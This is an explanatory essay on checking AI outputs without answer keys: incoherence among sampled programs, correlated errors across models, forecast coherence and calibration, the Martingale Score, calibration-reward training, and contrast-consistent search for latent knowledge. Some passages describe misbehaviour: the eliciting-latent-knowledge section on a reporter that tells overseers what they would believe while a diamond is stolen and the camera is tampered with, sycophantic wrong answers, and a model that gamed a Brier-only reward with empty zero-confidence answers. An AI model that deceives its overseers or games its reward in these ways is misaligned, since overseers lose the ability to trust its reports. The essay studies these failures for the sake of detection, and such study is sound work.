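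For example, suppose a model writes programs that check whether a year is a leap year, and 30% of them wrongly treat 1900 as one. For the input 1900, the error is 0.3 and the incoherence, the probability that two programs disagree, is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The theorem therefore guarantees an error of at least half of that, 0.21. If 70% of the programs make the mistake, the error rises to 0.7 but the incoherence is still 0.42. If they all make it, the error is 1 and the incoherence is 0, so disagreement proves that there is an error but perfect agreement doesn't rule one out.

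Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task. To compare them, the researchers generated 1,000 inputs by randomly altering the benchmarks' own test inputs, and ran two randomly chosen programs on each. The two choices could fall on the same program, which makes the measured incoherence about a tenth too low. Averaged over the models, the results were as follows:

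| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 426 | 164 |
| Mean error | 30% | 10.5% |
| Mean incoherence | 12% | 5.6% |
| Rank correlation between error and incoherence | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Detection rate: share of tasks with errors where programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Mean error on tasks where programs never disagreed | 19% | 4.7% |

The guaranteed minimum error is far below the actual error. On MBPP, an average incoherence of 12% implies an average error of at least 6%, but the actual average was 30%. Agreement was some evidence of correctness, since error was lower on tasks where the programs never disagreed, but it was still high on those tasks, at 19%.

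Detection also varied greatly between models. These are some of the HumanEval results:

| Model | Mean error | Detection rate | Mean error where programs never disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 28% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 7.2% | 75% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 70% | 4.6% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 21.4% | 92% | 2.6% |

Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest error of all 16 models, but agreement among its sampled answers gave almost no indication of whether they were correct. LLaMA 3 8B had a much higher error overall, yet was more reliable on the tasks where its answers agreed, presumably because those tasks were easy. The check does not always get weaker as models improve, since DeepSeek-Coder R1 was nearly as accurate as Claude 4 Sonnet and its errors were much easier to detect.

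Valentin and colleagues also ranked the models by how many tasks showed any disagreement. This ranking almost matched the one based on correct answers, with rank correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. They conclude that incoherence can reliably replace an answer key for ranking models. That conclusion seems too strong, because a model can be consistent without being accurate. DeepSeek-Coder R1 had the lowest mean error on MBPP, at 23%, but three models had lower mean incoherence. One of them, LLaMA 4 Maverick, had a mean error of 30%.

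The score also depends on how the researchers sample. With GPT-4o on MBPP, sampling two programs per task gave a detection rate of 40%, ten gave 72% and fifty gave 81%, while the cost rose from about $2 to $44. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less probable tokens more likely, from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81%. A developer could therefore get a better incoherence score by lowering the temperature, even if the programs were no more correct.

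Disagreement proves error only if each input has exactly one correct output. If a task doesn't say what to do with an empty list, two sensible programs may behave differently. At least one of them will differ from the benchmark's reference program, but a user might be happy with either. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some task descriptions may be ambiguous and some reference programs wrong.

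Valentin and colleagues also prove that 299 trials, each with two new programs and a new input, will reveal a disagreement at least 95% of the time if incoherence is at least 1%. This test can certify only that a model's programs agree, although the paper describes it as a way to certify that they are correct, because incoherence sets a minimum for the error but no maximum.

### Bias and variance

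Statisticians split error into bias, which is the error of the average answer, and variance, which is the spread of the answers around that average. Repeated sampling can reveal variance, but measuring bias requires knowing the right answer.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this split to study how AI systems fail. One of their versions represents each answer as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Let *y* be the list for the right answer, *f* the list for a sampled answer and *f̄* the average over samples. Then

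$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - f\rVert^2 = \underbrace{\lVert y - \bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar f - f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The squared distance between two different answers is 2, so the left side is twice the probability of error, *E*. The variance is the probability that two samples differ, *I*. The equation therefore becomes 2*E* = bias² + *I*. Since bias² can't be negative, *E* must be at least *I*/2, which is Valentin and colleagues' theorem. Their score leaves out the bias² term.

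In the bridge example, two answers drawn at random with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 differ with probability 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. The bias depends on which date is right:

| Right answer | Error | Incoherence | Bias² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 (six answers) | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 1923 (three answers) | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 1930 (one answer) | 0.9 | 0.54 | 1.26 |

Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance. Unlike *I*, it can't be computed without the right answer. In the bridge example, it is 68% if 1932 is right and 30% if 1930 is right. It is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake.

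We can use this ratio to estimate how much a model's samples share errors. In Valentin and colleagues' averages, variance accounts for about 20% of the error on MBPP and 27% on HumanEval, or slightly more after correcting for the low measurements. On HumanEval, variance accounts for about 6% of the error for Claude 4 Sonnet and 46% for LLaMA 3 8B. Most of the error in these experiments was therefore bias, although ambiguous tasks may account for some of it.

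The proportion changes with the task. Hägele and colleagues sampled at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. Errors became more inconsistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were at least as inconsistent as smaller models' errors, though that trend was noisy. Checking for disagreement may therefore work best on long, difficult problems. It may work worst on easy questions given to strong models, which would fit Claude Sonnet 4's results on HumanEval's short tasks.

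Hägele and colleagues also averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias didn't change. More samples from the same model can't remove a mistake the model makes by default.

### Polling several models

Asking different models might help with bias, because one model might not make a mistake that another always makes. How much this helps depends on how independent the models' mistakes are.

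*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on HuggingFace's leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that shared errors were systematic enough to be used to classify models.

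Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some of this overlap may come from faulty answer keys, since accurate models would tend to agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. But if most of the shared errors are real, choosing the most accurate models for a panel also means choosing models that are more likely to be wrong together.

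*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The lower result suggests that the models shared many errors, unless most of them were much weaker than the best one.

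At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes to mean that the collective "knows" the answer. But 15 models guessing at random on four-option questions would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. The comparison with the best single model is also a little unfair to voting. Even with independent errors, combining a model that is right 90% of the time with two that are right 70% of the time gives a majority vote that is right only 86.8% of the time. Someone without an answer key doesn't know which model is best, so they can only choose between the vote and a model picked with less information.

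## Coherent probabilities and calibrated confidence

A majority vote counts every answer equally, whether the model was nearly certain or guessing. If we ask the model for probabilities, we can check immediately whether they are consistent with each other. Once we know the right answers, we can also check how accurate the probabilities were, since forecasts can pass either check and fail the other.

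### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could assign all of them. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and an event can't be more probable than something it implies. We can check coherence without knowing whether the events happened.

We can measure accuracy only once we know the outcome. A common measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. If *q* is the stated probability, and *a* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is (*q* − *a*)². Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

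Suppose a football team wins half its matches, and nobody can tell in advance which half. Before every match, Nina gives a probability of 0.9 that the team will win and 0.1 that it won't. Omar says 0.6 and 0.5. Nina's forecasts are coherent, while Omar's add up to 1.1. But their average Brier scores for "the team will win" are

$$\text{Nina: } 0.5(0.9-1)^2 + 0.5(0.9-0)^2 = 0.41, \qquad \text{Omar: } 0.5(0.6-1)^2 + 0.5(0.6-0)^2 = 0.26.$$

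Omar is incoherent but much more accurate. He is also better calibrated. Only half of Nina's 90% claims come true, a gap of 40 percentage points, while the gap for Omar's 60% claims is 10. A standard summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts *N* claims into bins by stated confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

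Here |*Bₘ*| is the number of claims in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are true, and conf is their average stated confidence. Computing acc requires outcomes, so nobody can measure calibration from the forecasts alone.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. Suppose another team wins 60% of its matches. Before half of them, Petra gives a 60% chance of a win and a 50% chance of no win, and before the other half she gives 50% and 40%. Every pair is incoherent, but she is perfectly calibrated. Her 60% claims come true 60% of the time, and her 40% claims come true 40% of the time. Half of her 50% claims predict a win and come true 60% of the time, while the other half predict no win and come true 40% of the time, so overall 50% of them come true.

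Forecasts can also be coherent and calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster, also perfectly calibrated, says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest. Both have an ECE of 0, but the second has a better Brier score (0.09 versus 0.21) because the Brier score also rewards telling wet days from dry ones.

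### De Finetti's result

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone who believes that an event has a 60% chance. Their expected penalty under the Brier score is 0.24 if they say 0.60 and 0.2425 if they say 0.65. If the penalty were the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, saying 0.65 would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, and claiming certainty would lower it to 0.40.

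In 1974, the statistician Bruno de Finetti used the Brier score to argue that forecasts should be coherent, because for every incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty whatever happens. Predd and colleagues prove this for every continuous proper scoring rule, and also prove that no coherent set of forecasts can be improved on in this way. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) is about the weakest assumptions under which the result still holds.

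Omar could replace his 0.6 and 0.5 with 0.55 and 0.45:

| Forecasts (win, no win) | Total penalty if the team wins | Total penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Omar: 0.6, 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Omar, corrected: 0.55, 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| Even odds: 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nina: 0.9, 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Plotting each pair of forecasts as a point shows why this works. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the total penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. Coherent forecasts lie on the line between the outcomes. Omar's point is off the line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both outcomes. The proof for larger sets of events uses the same idea.

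Omar therefore has a good reason to correct his forecasts, but the theorem doesn't identify which coherent forecast is closest to the truth. The only coherent forecasts that beat his in both outcomes put the probability of a win between about 0.547 and 0.552, which excludes the true frequency of 0.5. The theorem also doesn't rank Nina's forecasts against even odds, because both are coherent. Switching to even odds would reduce Nina's average total penalty from 0.82 to 0.50, while Omar's correction lowers his penalty by only 0.005.

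### Checking forecasts before the outcome

Coherence checks are attractive for forecasting models because they don't require knowing the outcome, which may be years away. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested models with paired relations like those in Pres and colleagues' consistency function. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup should, to be coherent, give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check can't show which.

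GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often failed these checks. For example, they sometimes predicted that a sporting record would be worse in a later year, which is impossible. But a system can fail some checks and still be good at its task overall. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. They rotated and mirrored 200,000 positions where this makes no difference to the game. The program's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. Letting it search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

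*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) examines whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. The study tested eight language models, most of them both with and without chain-of-thought prompting. The questions included 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 model-generated questions based on news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o wrote logically related questions, such as a question's negation or a combination of two questions, and each forecaster answered every question separately.

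Their main measure of inconsistency comes from betting. De Finetti had also defined coherence through the prices at which someone is willing to trade, as *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) describes. Paleka and colleagues treat a model's probabilities as prices that a trader can change. If the trader moves the price of a claim from *p* to *p*′, they earn ln(*p*′/*p*) if the claim is true and ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it is false. The violation is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee whatever happens. For an event *x* and its negation, with forecasts *F*, it is

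$$V = -2\ln\Big(\sqrt{F(x)\,(1-F(\neg x))} + \sqrt{(1-F(x))\,F(\neg x)}\Big).$$

Omar's forecasts give a violation of about 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. A trader who moves his prices to about 0.55 and 0.45 gains about one cent per dollar of market subsidy whether or not the team wins. Nina's forecasts give a violation of 0, although a trader who knew the team's record could make far more from her on average. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as Omar's do, but their violation is about 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

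The table shows the ten checks and how strongly violations of each correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
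| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no more probable than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
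| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals its average over Q and not-Q | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks gave the best indication of accuracy, which may be because guessing the same number every time doesn't satisfy them. Paleka and colleagues note that a model can pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks by always answering 50%. That model would fail the conditional check, since 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. But a model could pass all ten checks by treating every basic question as an independent coin toss and calculating the combinations correctly, and its Brier score on the basic questions would be 0.25.

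The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because they come from at most 15 forecasters, after Paleka and colleagues excluded any that did worse than random guessing. Better models may be both more consistent and more accurate, so consistency may indicate little beyond a model's general ability. The models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. The combined consistency measure correlated only slightly more strongly, although the conditional checks correlated much more strongly.

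### Making a forecaster consistent

If consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that generates questions related to the original one and asks the underlying model for a forecast on each. It then calculates how the trader would adjust these forecasts and returns the adjusted forecast for the original question. The program can repeat this, using its own adjusted forecasts as inputs.

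Repetition is expensive. Enforcing every check takes 49 model calls per question, and the number multiplies by 49 with each further round. Paleka and colleagues estimated a cost of $2,500 per question for four rounds, even with the small model GPT-4o mini. They therefore enforced only three of the checks. These are the results on news questions after four rounds:

| Check enforced | Violation of that check, before and after | Average violation over all ten checks | Brier score |
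|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every version became more consistent on the checks it enforced. But enforcing negation made the forecasts less accurate and less consistent overall, and violations of the conditional check more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131. Enforcing paraphrase or expected evidence improved accuracy a little. Paleka and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not reliably improve, and warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting better.

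This is consistent with de Finetti's result, which guarantees only a lower total penalty for a question and its negation. The penalty for the original question can still rise. When the team wins, Omar's correction raises his penalty for "the team will win" from 0.16 to about 0.20, while his penalty for the negation falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. If GPT-4o mini is worse at forecasting negated questions, mixing those forecasts into its answers would make the answers worse. Enforcing consistency across paraphrases instead averages forecasts from different wordings, which might help by reducing random variation.

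Consistency checks therefore seem more useful for finding errors than for fixing them. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Developers can run these checks now but will have to wait for the outcomes to learn whether the most consistent forecasters were also the most accurate.

### Predictable changes of mind

Another test compares a model's beliefs before and after it reasons about a question. A rational reasoner who expects to become more confident should already be more confident, so their current belief equals their expected future belief. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

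He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a measurement. They collect beliefs before and after reasoning on many questions and fit the line

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_1\, b_{\text{before}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon.$$

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁, and should be about 0 if the starting belief doesn't predict the change. If the score is 0.1 and beliefs of 0.5 don't change on average, a belief of 0.8 will tend to rise by 0.03 and a belief of 0.2 to fall by 0.03. He et al. call this pattern belief entrenchment, because the model moves further towards what it already believed.

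They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a paper. A judge model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper acceptance and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from 0.

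In forecasting, model setups with slopes further from 0 tended to have worse Brier scores. This link didn't appear for paper acceptance, the other subject with known outcomes, and He et al. suggest that this is because acceptance decisions are noisy. They controlled for some differences between setups, such as the model and the prompt, but the forecasting result is still only a correlation.

Random errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the positive slopes, because if the judge's first estimate is too high, the change that follows will look too low, which pushes the slope down. But a systematic error could explain them. For instance, the judge might read the cautious wording at the start of a response as a belief close to 50%, even if the model already favours the answer it gives at the end.

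A positive slope might also reflect sound reasoning from underconfident initial beliefs. Suppose a model initially assigns 60% to claims that are true 80% of the time, and 40% to claims that are true 20% of the time. If it then reasons well, its beliefs will tend to move away from 50%, producing a positive slope. The martingale property holds in expectation under a reasoner's own beliefs, but the score measures how beliefs actually changed across real questions. It can therefore penalise poor initial calibration as well as a failure to update properly on evidence.

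He and colleagues suggest that developers could use the score as a training objective. Training on the score alone seems risky, because a model that never updates its beliefs has a slope of exactly 0 and would get a perfect score while ignoring all evidence. This is an extreme form of the stubbornness the score is supposed to detect.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence in an answer in several ways, including semantic entropy over repeated samples. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes an early alternative by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who prompted models to label answers as true or false and used the probability a model gave to "true" as its confidence. Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues cite work showing that models tend to be overconfident when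 they answer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual way of training reasoning models, can make this worse. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so guessing is not penalised and a lucky guess receives the same reward as a careful solution. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) adds that maximising the average reward can lead a model to put most of its probability on a single answer.

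Damani and colleagues instead train a model to give an answer *y* and a confidence *q*, and subtract the Brier score from the usual reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If *c* is 1 when *y* matches the correct answer *y*\* and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has probability *p* of being correct. The expected reward is then

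$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the model's average score is highest when it gives *q* = *p*, because any other value makes the last term larger. The average is then *p*², so the best answer to choose is the one most likely to be correct. For example, a model with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49 if it gives its confidence as 70% and 0.40 if it gives 100%.

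Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward were only the negative of the Brier score, a model that reported its true probability *p* of being right would have an expected reward of −*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest, at 0, when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and a certainly wrong answer is much easier to produce. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

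The logarithmic score is proper, like the Brier score, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier score in the reward, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt, unless the attempt has at least about a 65% chance of being right. In a toy task where the model predicted random draws from five options, the model trained with the logarithmic score chose an invalid option almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't collapse in this way and was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version.

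For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a modified version of HotpotQA. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, including general knowledge and maths:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA Brier score | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
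| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR plus a separate model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but much of the improvement on HotpotQA came from correcting the model's average confidence. The RLVR model's Brier score of 0.37 is what it would get by assigning 100% confidence to every answer. Assigning the base rate of 63% to every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.23 and an ECE of 0. That change alone would have achieved most of the reduction from 0.37 to 0.21.

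RLCR also taught the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, compared with 0.50, or chance, for RLVR. Giving more confident answers more weight in a majority vote improved accuracy over an ordinary vote, averaged across the seven sets of questions.

Results on another test set, CommonsenseQA, show how calibration alone can mislead. Every method was right about 90% of the time. The RLVR model claimed 85–100% confidence on all questions, as it did on every other test set. Damani and colleagues point out that it appeared well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because its usual confidence happened to match its accuracy there.

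The benefits varied with the model and the subject. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.38 for RLVR. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the errors were 0.23 and 0.36. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. These are also all small models, so the results don't show how well the method works on the strongest current ones.

Training for calibration also made the stated probabilities more coherent, although coherence wasn't part of the reward. When a question has only one correct answer, a model's confidence in the different answers it gives should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. On HotpotQA, the totals for the RLCR model were close to 100%. On unfamiliar questions they were often higher, though closer to 100% than the RLVR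 model's. A developer can run this check without an answer key, and a total above 100% shows that the model is overconfident in at least one answer.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether training for accuracy and calibration together involves a trade-off. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also finds that RLVR makes models overconfident in wrong answers, but argues that optimising for accuracy and for calibration pushes a model's parameters in conflicting directions. It proposes a method called DCPO that separates the two goals. The paper reports that DCPO matches the accuracy of GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and has the best calibration of the methods compared on maths and coding tests.

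This is consistent with Damani and colleagues' proof that the best response to their reward is both accurate and calibrated, because the proof describes the best response to each question, not how training reaches it. A model uses the same parameters to choose answers and to state its confidence, so an update that improves one may damage the other. The loss of accuracy was small in Damani and colleagues' experiments, at 0.9 percentage points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on maths. *RL-ARC* (2026), which builds on the same combined reward, aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which also allows for a small loss.

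RLCR and *RL-ARC* both need the correct answer to every training question. A developer without an answer key could replace it with the model's own majority answer, but *p* would then be the probability of agreeing with the majority. A model that always gave the same wrong answer would earn the highest possible reward by stating 100% confidence in it.

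## Contrast-consistent search: looking for truth in a model's activations

A model can write something false even when its activations contain the correct answer. For example, a model trained to imitate people may repeat a common misconception, and one trained to please them may give a wrong answer when they can't spot the error. Checking the model's text for coherence won't reveal the falsehood if the model repeats it every time. Some researchers have therefore looked for the correct answer in the model's activations, and one well-known method tries to find it by coherence alone.

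### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault in which an AI system guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate highest. In some of these futures, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so it still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report facts like the tampering.

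The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions, and train it on easy cases where people know what happened, but two very different reporters would do equally well. A "direct translator" puts what the system represents into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both report that the diamond has gone if the theft is obvious. If the tampering is undetectable, the direct translator still reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Any mistakes in the human labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

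Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters for inconsistency. Suppose two situations differ only in that the thief hides the tampering slightly better in one. A human simulator would report tampering only where it was hidden less well, which should look suspicious. But a reporter could instead learn to give whatever answers pass the checks. They suspected that there is always some way to do this, since otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. They also thought their argument was far from conclusive, and that some check might make honesty the easier strategy.

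### How the method works

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, and leaves the model unchanged. The training uses yes-or-no questions but not the correct answers.

The first step is to write out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻). One of them is true, but the method doesn't use any information about which one. The model processes each text, and the researchers record its activation at the last token.

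The two activations differ most obviously because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. They hope the main difference left within each pair comes from one text being true and the other false.

The probe then takes a weighted sum of the numbers in each adjusted activation and converts it to a value *p* between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

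$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The consistency loss is the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. By itself, it would allow a probe to output 0.5 for everything. The confidence loss penalises this, but by itself it would allow a probe to output 0 for everything. These are the losses for some possible outputs:

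| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

To answer a question, the method averages *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), and treats a result above 0.5 as one answer and a result below 0.5 as the other. The last two rows have the same loss, so training can't determine which side means "yes". Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling was more accurate on the test questions, so a probe can't score below 50%. Choosing this way requires the correct answers, although they also described a way to choose without them.

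The third and fourth rows show that the loss always favours more extreme outputs, even when the model is unsure. The loss isn't a proper scoring rule like the Brier score, so the outputs aren't estimates of how confident the model is.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models, including T5 and GPT-J, on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the test sets. For the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that the two possible answers were equally common. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS recovered only part of what the activations contained.

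In the most striking result, beginning prompts with several wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of answers from one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is thin evidence that a model can represent the truth while writing something else, because most of the models weren't misled by these prompts. Burns and colleagues also found that beginning with correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the extra text may simply have confused UnifiedQA. When they took activations from the part of the model that produces its output, the wrongly answered questions also reduced the accuracy of CCS, from 81.0% to 73.5%.

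### Why the losses don't single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of a question satisfies CCS's consistency conditions. This contradicts the premise CCS relies on, that few features other than truth satisfy them.

Let *h* be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't. Define a probe by *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. Then

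$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0.$$

The second loss is 0 because one of *h* and 1 − *h* is always 0. The probe's answer to the question is ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*. It therefore answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters, and its loss is as low as possible. For a thousand questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and for each set there is a probe that gives those answers with zero loss. Real probes can't output exactly 0 or 1, but they can get very close.

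A second theorem covers imperfect probes. If we replace both of a probe's outputs *p* with 1 − *p* on any chosen set of questions, outputs that added up to 1.1, for example, will add up to 0.9, so the consistency loss stays the same. The confidence loss also stays the same if it treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues made to the original formula. We can therefore turn any trained probe into one that gives any other set of answers with the same loss. This is a precise version of the alternative systems objection to coherentism.

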